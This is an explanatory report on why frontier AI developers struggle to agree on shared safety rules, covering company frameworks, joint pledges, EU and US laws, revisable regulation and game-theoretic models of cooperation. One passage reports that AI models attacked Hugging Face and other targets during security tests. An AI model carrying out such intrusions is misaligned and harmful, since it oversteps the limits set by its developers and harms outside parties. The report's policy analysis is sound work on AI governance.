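# Shared safety rules for advanced AI: why developers struggle to agree on them and how they can be revised

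## What shared safety rules for AI developers are and which exist today

Shared safety rules for AI developers are duties that several companies building the most capable AI systems accept in the same form, such as testing each new model for dangerous abilities or holding it back until certain protections work. A full set of these duties is a shared safety protocol. As of December 2026, no complete protocol exists. Each company still works mainly from rules it wrote for itself, but there are also some joint promises, a European code and a few recent laws.

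A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. That level keeps changing, so legislators use a proxy in legal definitions, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that the choice of threshold matters. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only if the developer takes in at least $500 million a year. The European Union puts its heaviest duties on models trained with 10²⁵ or more. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed about eighteen models above the European threshold, of which California's law covered at most three. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers often don't publish their training figures.

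Developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, before release because they do not know its abilities beforehand. Those abilities come from training rather than being written line by line, and some are unintended. Release is also hard to undo, especially if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, because anyone can then keep a copy. Developers need to test a model first to decide whether to restrict its release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

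Checking a model just before release may be too late, though. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A company may already be using a model that it has not released.

### What a company safety framework contains

A company safety framework is a document in which one developer sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. At the core of most of them is a conditional promise. The clause below is invented, and simpler than a real one:

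> Before releasing a model, and every six months afterwards, the Company will test how much the model helps a person with a first degree in science to make a known biological weapon, compared with using a search engine alone. If the model gives substantial help, the Company will not release it until filters block at least 99 per cent of test requests for such help and the model's weights are secure against theft by organised criminals. The head of safety will report the results to the board, and an outside assessor will review them once a year.

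The example covers only biological weapons, while a real framework usually lists several risks. The capability threshold, the level of ability at which the safeguards become compulsory, is "substantial help" to a science graduate. The evaluation is the comparison with a search engine. Testers call the difference "uplift", and they measure it because a model that only repeats what a library offers adds little danger. The safeguards are the filters and the protection of the weights. The example's last sentence deals with accountability.

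The clause leaves much open. It does not put a number on "substantial" or specify any consequence for a breach. The company chooses the test requests, and poorly worded requests will make the model seem less capable than a determined user would find it. Even if the model meets the 99 per cent requirement, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success.

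### Four kinds of instrument

Safety rules for developers come in four legal forms, which differ in who writes them and who can enforce them.

A company's management writes its safety framework and can rewrite it. The company also enforces the framework itself, through its board or a safety committee. Unless a law attaches consequences to breaking it, outsiders can do little beyond complaining publicly or arguing that the company misled its customers.

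In a joint voluntary pledge, several companies sign one text, usually after a government or foundation has brought them together. Signing makes it embarrassing to back out quietly, but it gives regulators no power to punish a company that does. When six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, President Trump described it as "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The newest pledge is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after a meeting that King Charles III had called, LaCasse reported on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

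A code or technical standard is more detailed, specifying which tests to run, how to run them and what records to keep. It is written by specialists in a standards organisation, a public institute or an industry body. By itself it binds only those who have accepted it, but it gains force when a law, a contract or an insurer refers to it. The AI Security Institute is at an early stage of this process. It wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and it says it does not want to make requirements compulsory. The EU's code of practice is much further along, since a company can sign it to show that it meets the AI Act.

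A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Its great advantage over the other forms is that a public authority can enforce it against companies that never agreed to it. It applies only within the legislature's jurisdiction, but companies based elsewhere must comply if they want to sell there.

Some rules also combine these forms. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law sets the topics and makes the framework legally binding, but the developer chooses most of the wording, so one that promises little under each topic has little to comply with.

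### From the White House pledges to Seoul

Voluntary rules began in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments at the White House. They pledged to test their models before release with the help of outside experts, share information about risks and guard their model weights. Days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practices.

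Neither step committed a company to naming in advance the level of danger at which it would stop. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed this in 2023. The first framework built on the idea appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The idea became a joint promise at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere in Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks naming the risks they "deemed intolerable" and how they would keep those risks in check. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes their promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case. The frameworks were due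 before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Twenty companies had committed to publishing a framework, and twelve had done so by the end of 2025. Of the other eight, according to the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The number did not grow after the French summit; METR counted the same twelve companies in March and December 2025.

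### What the published frameworks share

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way to update the document. Eleven describe security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often they will test, and nine state conditions under which they would halt a release. Eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, a precaution against missing them as the clumsy tester in the invented clause could.

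Developers agree least on the promises that could cost them the most. The Seoul text covered development as well as deployment, yet METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Between METR's March edition and its later one, the number of frameworks with such conditions rose from seven to eight, and the number with accountability measures rose from ten to twelve.

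These counts cover what companies wrote down, not how strict the promises are or whether anyone kept them. METR also helped invent the type of document it is comparing. Those who have graded companies' conduct are more critical. CSIS cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

The risks overlap a good deal. Going by METR's list, eleven of the twelve companies cover biological or chemical weapons; Cohere, which concentrates on harms to its business customers, is the exception. Six cover the automation of AI research, where a model speeds up the making of its successors. But companies that name the same risk draw the line in different places. For biological weapons the versions that METR compared read roughly as follows:

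- Anthropic acts when a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.
- OpenAI's "High" level is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, measured against the tools available in 2021.
- Microsoft's "high" level is meaningful uplift to someone with a scientific education working on a known threat, or to an expert with a doctorate working on a new one.
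- Google DeepMind looks at the additional expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI, when people with low to medium resources use the model.

The same test results could put a model above one company's threshold and below another's, and there is no agreed standard for choosing between the thresholds. METR noted in March 2025 that no consensus existed on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. Ten months earlier, governments meeting in Seoul had set out to develop proposals on the subject with the companies.

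### The laws of 2025 and the push of 2026

After Seoul, the summits gradually shifted towards investment and adoption, and American states took up safety rules instead. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, and found the same four duties in all of them: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. The details differ, however. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California typically allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

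Agreement on the four common duties is weak evidence that they suffice, because the texts containing them had many authors and advisers in common. CSIS traces the duties to a small circle of companies, academics and campaigners who took part in one negotiation after another. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, backed an earlier Californian bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code. CSIS regards the shared duties as a minimum.

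In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security test. Many called the incident a "warning shot", according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), and it set off the latest push for common rules. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions by their own models (ABC News, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026), so the problem was not limited to one company. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries into the Hugging Face case. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling the agents "rogue" in discussion of these inquiries, because the word draws attention away from managers' decisions. For the same reason, shared rules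 need to assign each duty to someone who can make decisions.

By mid-September, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It appears in the table among the main instruments.

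| Instrument | Kind | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Own framework | From September 2023 | Twelve public at the end of 2025; each company revises its own |
| White House commitments | Joint pledge | July 2023 | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | Joint pledge | May 2024 | Voluntary; 20 signatories |
| White House Accord | Joint pledge | September 2026 | Voluntary; six companies; first deadlines on 31 December |
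| Dumfries House Principles | Joint pledge | December 2026 | Voluntary; newly public |
| EU code of practice | Code | July 2025 | Open to signature; linked to the AI Act |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Standards body | Plan reported September 2026 | Founders hope to launch by early 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Statute | 2024 | In force |
| California SB 53 | Statute | Signed September 2025 | In force |
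| New York RAISE Act | Statute | Signed December 2025 | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Statute | 2026 | Approved by June; requires outside evaluation |

Even the binding texts let companies set the central limits themselves. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer defines its own thresholds for catastrophic capability. A signatory of the EU code defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that its models have not yet reached, according to the passages that METR reprints. The companies in the White House Accord have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Two developers could meet all of these duties and still release models with quite different levels of danger.

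## Choosing between fixed laws and rules built to be revised

Lawmakers left the central limits to the companies partly because they did not know where to set them. CSIS explains that the EU kept its duties for frontier developers broad and moved the detail into a code because generative AI was so new. The EU could have written exact limits into the law and accepted that some would turn out wrong. Fixed limits are easier to plan for and enforce, and they are the better choice when the knowledge behind them is stable, but for frontier AI that knowledge can change within months.

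### Acting before the evidence is in

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the underlying difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young, a government can still change its course easily, but it knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him on the problem with waiting for proof: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then people have built businesses and habits around the technology and will resist restrictions on it.

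Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct, and keeping several technical options open so that nobody depends on just one. Genus and Stirling write that, on this view, many small installations make it easier to change course than a few very large ones. Frontier AI does badly by that standard because it has only a handful of developers and relies on enormous data centres.

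*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on environmental and safety risks, finds that regulators have done better than the dilemma suggests. They usually acted late, for example after millions of polluting cars were already on the road, but then caught up. They did best when a new product caused harm in a familiar way, such as through a pollutant whose chemistry scientists already understood. They also did well with nuclear power and airliners, where failures are hard to predict but competent operators can build in several layers of protection. They had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, harms that depend on how people react, and capabilities that are broad and hard to define.

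AI mostly belongs with the difficult cases. Like nuclear power, it has only a few companies at the frontier, but that advantage disappears for any model whose weights are public. Rules that arrive late are also tolerable only if the damage done before then is neither sudden nor irreversible.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the policymaker's side of the problem as an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench policies that do not work, and acting too late can leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried that a technology would become too entrenched to change, and the report adds that a bad rule can become entrenched too.

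The paper presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. The law makes companies disclose the evidence behind the safeguards they choose and lets public bodies verify the companies' claims. Lawmakers can then use the results to write better rules. On this reading, SB 53 is partly a way to collect information, and its weak requirements are a serious problem mainly if nobody uses that information to write stronger ones.

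### Planned adaptation

One way to make sure that somebody uses the option to revise a rule is to commit to a review in advance. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) use the term "planned adaptation" for policies that meet two conditions. The regulator has promised beforehand to re-evaluate the policy from scratch, and someone makes a systematic effort to produce new facts for that re-evaluation. A law that a legislature amends in a hurry after a disaster does not count as planned adaptation.

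The researchers searched American regulation for examples and found few. They assembled 32 initiatives that reportedly involved revising existing rules: 19 by agencies concerned with the environment, health or safety, 4 by agencies in other fields and 9 that applied across the government. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had taken place or changed anything substantial. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. They also excluded a few programmes that changed rules without gathering evidence and several that gathered evidence without changing rules, including a highway safety programme whose staff knew of no rule that its studies had altered. Five cases remained. Because the search was informal, five out of 32 is not a success rate for reviews in general, but the result does suggest that a promise to review achieves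 little by itself.

The most developed of the five is the American limit on particulate matter, the fine particles in polluted air. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind its national air standards every five years. Agency researchers summarise the health evidence, and outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform future reviews. Regulators first targeted visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles did more harm. McCray and colleagues cite rough estimates that controlling these particles accounts for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation.

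Air safety reviews respond to incidents rather than follow a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and it also studies near misses. It has issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of them. AI would need a similar system for events such as the Hugging Face attack, since an incident can reveal a bad rule long before its next scheduled review.

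In both of these programmes, the rule changes only when a regulator acts. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, distinguish this from intrinsic adaptation, in which the rule adjusts automatically by a formula written into it. Their example is the permit reserve in a carbon market run by several north-eastern American states, which releases extra permits when the price reaches a preset level. An intrinsic rule adjusts quickly but only in ways its drafters foresaw, while a planned review is slower but can change any part of the rule. A hybrid rule combines automatic adjustment with planned review.

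Bennear and Wiener would first ask whether the balance of benefits and costs is likely to change much. If not, a fixed rule will do. If so, a self-adjusting rule requires enough data to set its triggers now, and the politics of later changes also matter. The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), an essay on their later research, likewise argues that reviews are most valuable, and should come soonest, where circumstances change quickly, and that some rules do not need them.

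### How compute thresholds go out of date

Frontier AI changes rapidly, so a fixed threshold for training compute can soon become outdated. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. At that rate, it takes 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the difference between the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶.

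Legislation takes longer than that. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Parliament and the member states had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, before it was published in July 2024. They amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service has since updated.

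Experts' labels become outdated just as quickly. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still listed 10²⁶ operations as "above the frontier", following a classification from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released a month earlier.

As developers use more computing power, a fixed compute threshold covers more models, including many that are no longer near the frontier. As their methods improve, developers can also build dangerous models with too little computation to reach the threshold. Epoch AI concludes that a compute-based rule must either cover a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. Raising the threshold exempts models that are no longer near the frontier, but it also exempts more of the dangerous models that need less computation, which is one reason to look for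 other measures.

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act permits updates to the threshold but sets no formula for them. The European AI Office can also place a smaller model under the heaviest duties if the model poses a systemic risk. In Bennear and Wiener's terms, a threshold that rose tenfold every 20 months would be intrinsic adaptation, while the power to designate a model leaves room for judgement, and a hybrid would use both.

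Naming a specific technique in a law causes similar problems. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, New York's legislators added a separate category to their RAISE bill for distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs. They later removed the category. CSIS thinks they probably realised that developers could find other ways to make small, powerful models that the bill would not have covered.

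Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above a threshold, however recently the threshold was set. A list by Epoch AI that stops around mid-2025 has 33 models above 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that might be. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, while the Epoch figures that CSIS used put the same model above 10²⁶. Epoch inferred the lower number from test scores. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to move GPT-4.5 across California's threshold. Requiring developers to report how many operations they used would help, but revising the threshold would not.

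Proposals can also go out of date before anyone enacts them. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the AI principles and legislative ideas a House task force published in December 2024 had been "rendered obsolete" (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Johnson blamed both technological progress and the "elusive" consensus in Congress, but only technological progress is a reason to make rules revisable. His remark also served to explain why Congress had passed nothing, so it is weak evidence about the proposals themselves.

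### What a review is worth: an illustration

In this example with invented numbers, a regulator has to choose between a strict rule and a loose one, each equally likely to be right. The rule will last five years. If it is wrong, society loses 10 units a year, through accidents if the rule is too loose or lost benefits if it is too strict. If the regulator picks one and never revises it, there is an even chance of losing 50 units, so the average loss is 25.

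Now suppose the regulator reviews the rule once, after the first year, and follows evidence that points to the right rule 80 per cent of the time. Changing the rule costs 5. The average cost then has three parts:

| Part | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule in the first year | 50% × 10 | 5 |
| Changing the rule | 50% × 5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong rule in the remaining four years | 20% × 40 | 8 |
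| **Total** | | **15.5** |

The review saves 9.5 units, or more than a third of the cost. If *p* is the chance that the evidence is right and *c* is the cost of a change, the total cost with the review is 5 + *c*/2 + 40(1 − *p*). When a change costs 5, the review lowers the total only if the evidence is right more than about 56 per cent of the time, which is slightly better than chance. When the evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, the review lowers the total only if a change costs less than 24.

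Holding the same review after the second year raises the average cost to 18.5. Waiting is worthwhile only if the extra year makes the evidence right more than 90 per cent of the time.

For severe risks, a wrongly loose rule is worse than a wrongly strict one, but the example treats them as equally bad. Suppose a wrongly loose rule costs 30 a year and a wrongly strict one still costs 10. The regulator should then start with the strict rule. Leaving it alone costs 25 on average, as before, and the review reduces this only to 23.5. Loosening the rule is worthwhile only if the evidence is right more than about 78 per cent of the time, and that threshold rises with the severity of the possible accident.

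The example also leaves out the cost of the review and assumes that the regulator follows the evidence rather than the best-organised lobby. Several objections to revisable rules concern that assumption.

### Objections and replies

A company that has built its testing and security around one rule loses money when the rule changes. In *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, a draft report for a US government advisory body, Bennear and Wiener (2021) count such changes in rules as a real cost to society. They add that a company expecting a looser rule may put off complying with the current one. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would rather have a poor rule than a changing one.

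Fixed rules also change, often suddenly and after an accident, which is harder for a company to plan around than a scheduled review. Bennear and Wiener point out that the prospect of a review can also make the first agreement possible, because people accept a rule more readily when they know they can reopen it. For rival AI developers who cannot agree on where to set a limit, that benefit could outweigh the instability of revisable rules.

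Revisable rules also shift decisions from elected legislators to officials and committees. The European AI Office can designate a smaller model as covered without a new law. Under a provision that legislators dropped from California's SB 53, the attorney general would have told the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, and the legislature would have had to pass a new law to cover them. CSIS calls this procedure much slower but more democratic.

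Speed and democratic control conflict here, and careful drafting cannot remove the conflict. A legislature can reduce it by ordering the reviews itself and limiting what they may change. Congress, for instance, required the EPA to conduct the air-quality reviews. McCray and colleagues observe that planned adaptation generally came from outside the agencies, which seldom wanted it.

Rules built to be revised also risk capture, in which the regulated industry gains control of its own rules. Few people know enough to revise rules for frontier AI, and many of them work for the developers or soon will. After finishing their work on the Carnegie report, one of its writers joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the group of experts is, though they don't prove bias. Frequent reviews also favour whoever can afford to attend all of them.

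Fixed laws are no safer from industry pressure. Facing industry opposition, legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both the RAISE Act and SB 53 before the final votes. Separating the people who judge the evidence from the people who decide on the rule offers better protection, and all five programmes in the survey by McCray and colleagues do this. The American air accident investigation board was once part of the transport department. Congress made it independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners and critics charged that the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House had resisted the investigators' recommendations.

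Plenty of evidence supports the last objection, that reviews become a way of putting things off. The EPA missed its five-year deadlines, and several of its reviews began only after lawsuits. Regular reviews of American nutrition standards became occasional when their core funding ended. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to review rules with a "significant" effect on a "substantial" number of small organisations, but agencies have interpreted those words in ways that exempt many rules.

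The EU's 2026 revision drew the same complaint. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) judged the changes more cosmetic than real and concluded that the EU had only gained time. Raposo considers the AI Act too demanding, but someone who wanted a stricter law could object to the delay just as strongly. Postponement is tempting because people who disagree about what a rule should require can still agree to decide later. Keeping the old rule in force until a new one replaces it makes postponement much less tempting, because anyone who dislikes the old rule then has a reason to finish the review.

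### The undisclosed American testing framework

Flexible rules can also be secret. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 led the White House to consider requiring a review of the most capable models before release. CSIS reports that the executive order in June set up only a voluntary framework, under which companies give the government early access. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

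According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement and provides for access up to 30 days before release, but the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

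Officials can adapt an arrangement like this to each new model within days, faster than any statute can be changed. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, independent researchers cannot check whether the tests are any good, and the public cannot tell whether officials have tightened or relaxed the terms.

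Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the questions in a biological weapons test could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. Those risks don't justify hiding which abilities the government tests for, who decides on the result or when the terms last changed.

### A fixed duty and a revisable standard

Many of these problems become smaller if the rule has two layers. A statute defines the duty, who must meet it and the penalty for failing to. A standard under the statute describes how to meet the duty, and specialists can revise the standard without amending the statute.

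The EU has built something close to this. Its AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models four extra duties: to evaluate the model, to assess and reduce its risks, to report serious incidents and to maintain cybersecurity. The Act does not specify how to meet these duties, but the code of practice does, and it includes deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

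As an illustration, the invented clause on biological weapons could be divided like this:

| Part of the rule | Where it goes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test for help with biological weapons before release, and reduce the danger | Statute | The aim stays the same as models change |
| Which developers must comply | Principle in the statute, number in the standard | A compute threshold can be out of date in two years |
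| Comparison with a search engine | Standard | Researchers may find a better test |
| Filters that block 99 per cent of test requests | Standard, above a minimum in the statute | Attackers adapt, but some protection must always remain |
| Penalties and powers of inspection | Statute | Companies cannot impose these on one another |

It is hard to decide how much to put in the statute. A law that specifies too much has the same problem as the compute thresholds, and one that specifies too little can require almost nothing, as with SB 53. A legal minimum guards against the second problem, but the legislature has to know enough to set one.

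The statute should also set the date of the next review. Bennear and Wiener found, in preliminary results from documents and interviews, that American agencies are more likely to carry out periodic reviews when a statute specifically requires them. The EPA often missed the Clean Air Act's five-year deadline for reviews, but the agency's critics could go to court to enforce it.

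## Why competing companies hold back from a common agreement

A statute can bind a developer without its consent, but most of the shared rules on offer in December 2026 still require that consent. Developers hesitate to give it because a company that spends three months testing a model and fixing what it finds may lose customers to a rival that releases a similar model sooner. Each company might therefore refuse to go first, even if all of them would prefer that everyone test carefully.

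Economists study such situations with games in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Two of these games fit the developers' problem and call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by breaking the common rule even if everyone else keeps it, whereas in a stag hunt, it wants to keep the rule but fears that the others won't.

### A game in which cheating pays

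Suppose two developers have promised to hold back every new model until it passes safety tests. Each can keep the promise or secretly skip the tests. The invented numbers below show what each company gains in one period, say three months.

| | B keeps the promise | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A skips the tests** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

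A does better by skipping the tests, whether or not B keeps the promise. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. B is in the same position. If they play only once, both skip the tests and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping the promise.

Developers release models repeatedly, however, so a company that cheats today can lose its rival's cooperation later. Suppose each company keeps the promise until it discovers that the other has broken it, and skips the tests from then on. A company that cheats then earns 5 in every period until it is discovered and 1 in every period afterwards, while an honest company earns 3 throughout. Whether a company chooses to cheat depends on how much it values future earnings, which economists measure with a discount factor, *d*. A gain of 1 in the next period is worth *d* today, a gain of 1 two periods away is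 worth *d*², and so on.

If discovery takes *k* periods, honesty is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total and cheating is worth (5 − 4*d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good as cheating only if *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5, meaning the company must value a payoff *k* periods away at least half as much as the same payoff today. The discount factor *d* must be at least 0.50 if the rival notices after one period, 0.71 if it notices after two, and 0.84 if it notices after four.

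The discount factor falls with impatience, but also if a company thinks the contest may soon be over, because retaliation cannot hurt a company that has already won. Suppose a developer sees a 20 per cent chance each quarter that someone will get so far ahead that later rounds no longer matter. Its discount factor is then at most 0.8. It may keep the promise if its rival would catch it cheating within three quarters (0.8³ = 0.51), but not if that would take a year (0.8⁴ = 0.41). Believing that AI is about to take off therefore makes an agreement harder to keep, even though it also makes one more urgent.

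Companies can detect cheating sooner, for instance by giving outside evaluators lasting access to their work. They can also make cheating less profitable. If the only company to skip the tests earned 4 instead of 5, because customers or regulators punished it, the condition would loosen to *d*ᵏ ≥ 1/3. A discount factor of 0.76 would then be enough even if the cheating took a year to discover.

### A game in which trust is missing

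The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a company would most like to race ahead while others wait. That may be too pessimistic, since a serious accident could ruin the whole industry and harm the people who run it. A company that takes this risk seriously may prefer that all companies be careful, even if it gives up a head start. This case is called a stag hunt. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each could catch a hare alone.

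Suppose two companies each choose whether to be careful or to race. A company scores 4 if both are careful, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it is careful alone. Each company does best by making the same choice as the other. If *p* is the chance that the other company is careful, being careful scores 4*p* on average, and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is therefore the better choice only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

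An agreement among more companies requires much more trust. Suppose there are six developers, and even one that races would spoil the result for the careful ones. If the companies decide independently, each will comply only if *p*⁵, the chance that all five others comply, is at least two-thirds. It must therefore think each of the others is at least about 92 per cent likely to comply. If it puts that likelihood at 85 per cent, the chance that all five comply is only 44 per cent, and it will race, even though it would have preferred the agreement and doesn't suspect any particular company.

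Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way that outsiders could verify. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company alone would only change who is in front.

In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, which Felstead blames on a lack of trust. Some developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also saw no use for the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that today's models give researchers plenty to study.

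### Five conditions that favour cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describes how a "race to the bottom" on safety begins. One company cuts safety spending to move faster, and its rivals do the same to keep up. Each ends up in about the same position as before, but with a more dangerous product. An agreement to stop this would leave the companies free to compete on everything else.

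The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the four payoffs in the stag hunt, so this example can show how much each one matters.

| Condition | Change in the stag hunt | Trust needed between two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 67% |
| Shared upside: mutual care is worth more | 4 rises to 5 | 50% |
| Low exposure: being careful alone costs less | 0 rises to 1 | 50% |
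| Low advantage: racing alone brings less | 3 falls to 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside: mutual racing is worse | 2 falls to 1 | 50% |

The four changes have equal effects only because of the numbers chosen here. With six companies, any one of the changes lowers the trust needed in each rival from 92 to 87 per cent, so better payoffs alone don't help a large group much.

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't usually cut safety to get ahead. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe medicines expensive for the maker. These pressures are weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. Askell and colleagues concede, though, that being first may matter less than companies think, because late entrants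 can learn from the leader's mistakes.

Askell and colleagues also warn that real cooperation is a matter of degree and that companies can break an agreement without meaning to. Under the invented clause on biological weapons, one developer could honestly conclude that its model did not give "substantial help", while a rival saw the same results as a breach. Because distrust leads to more distrust, they see value in some forgiveness. An agreement can provide for it by requiring an inquiry before anyone retaliates.

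### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model of an AI race to show that the risk of disaster can increase when rival teams know more about each other's capabilities, even though sharing information might be expected to build trust.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With a larger μ, winning depends more on capability and less on risk-taking.

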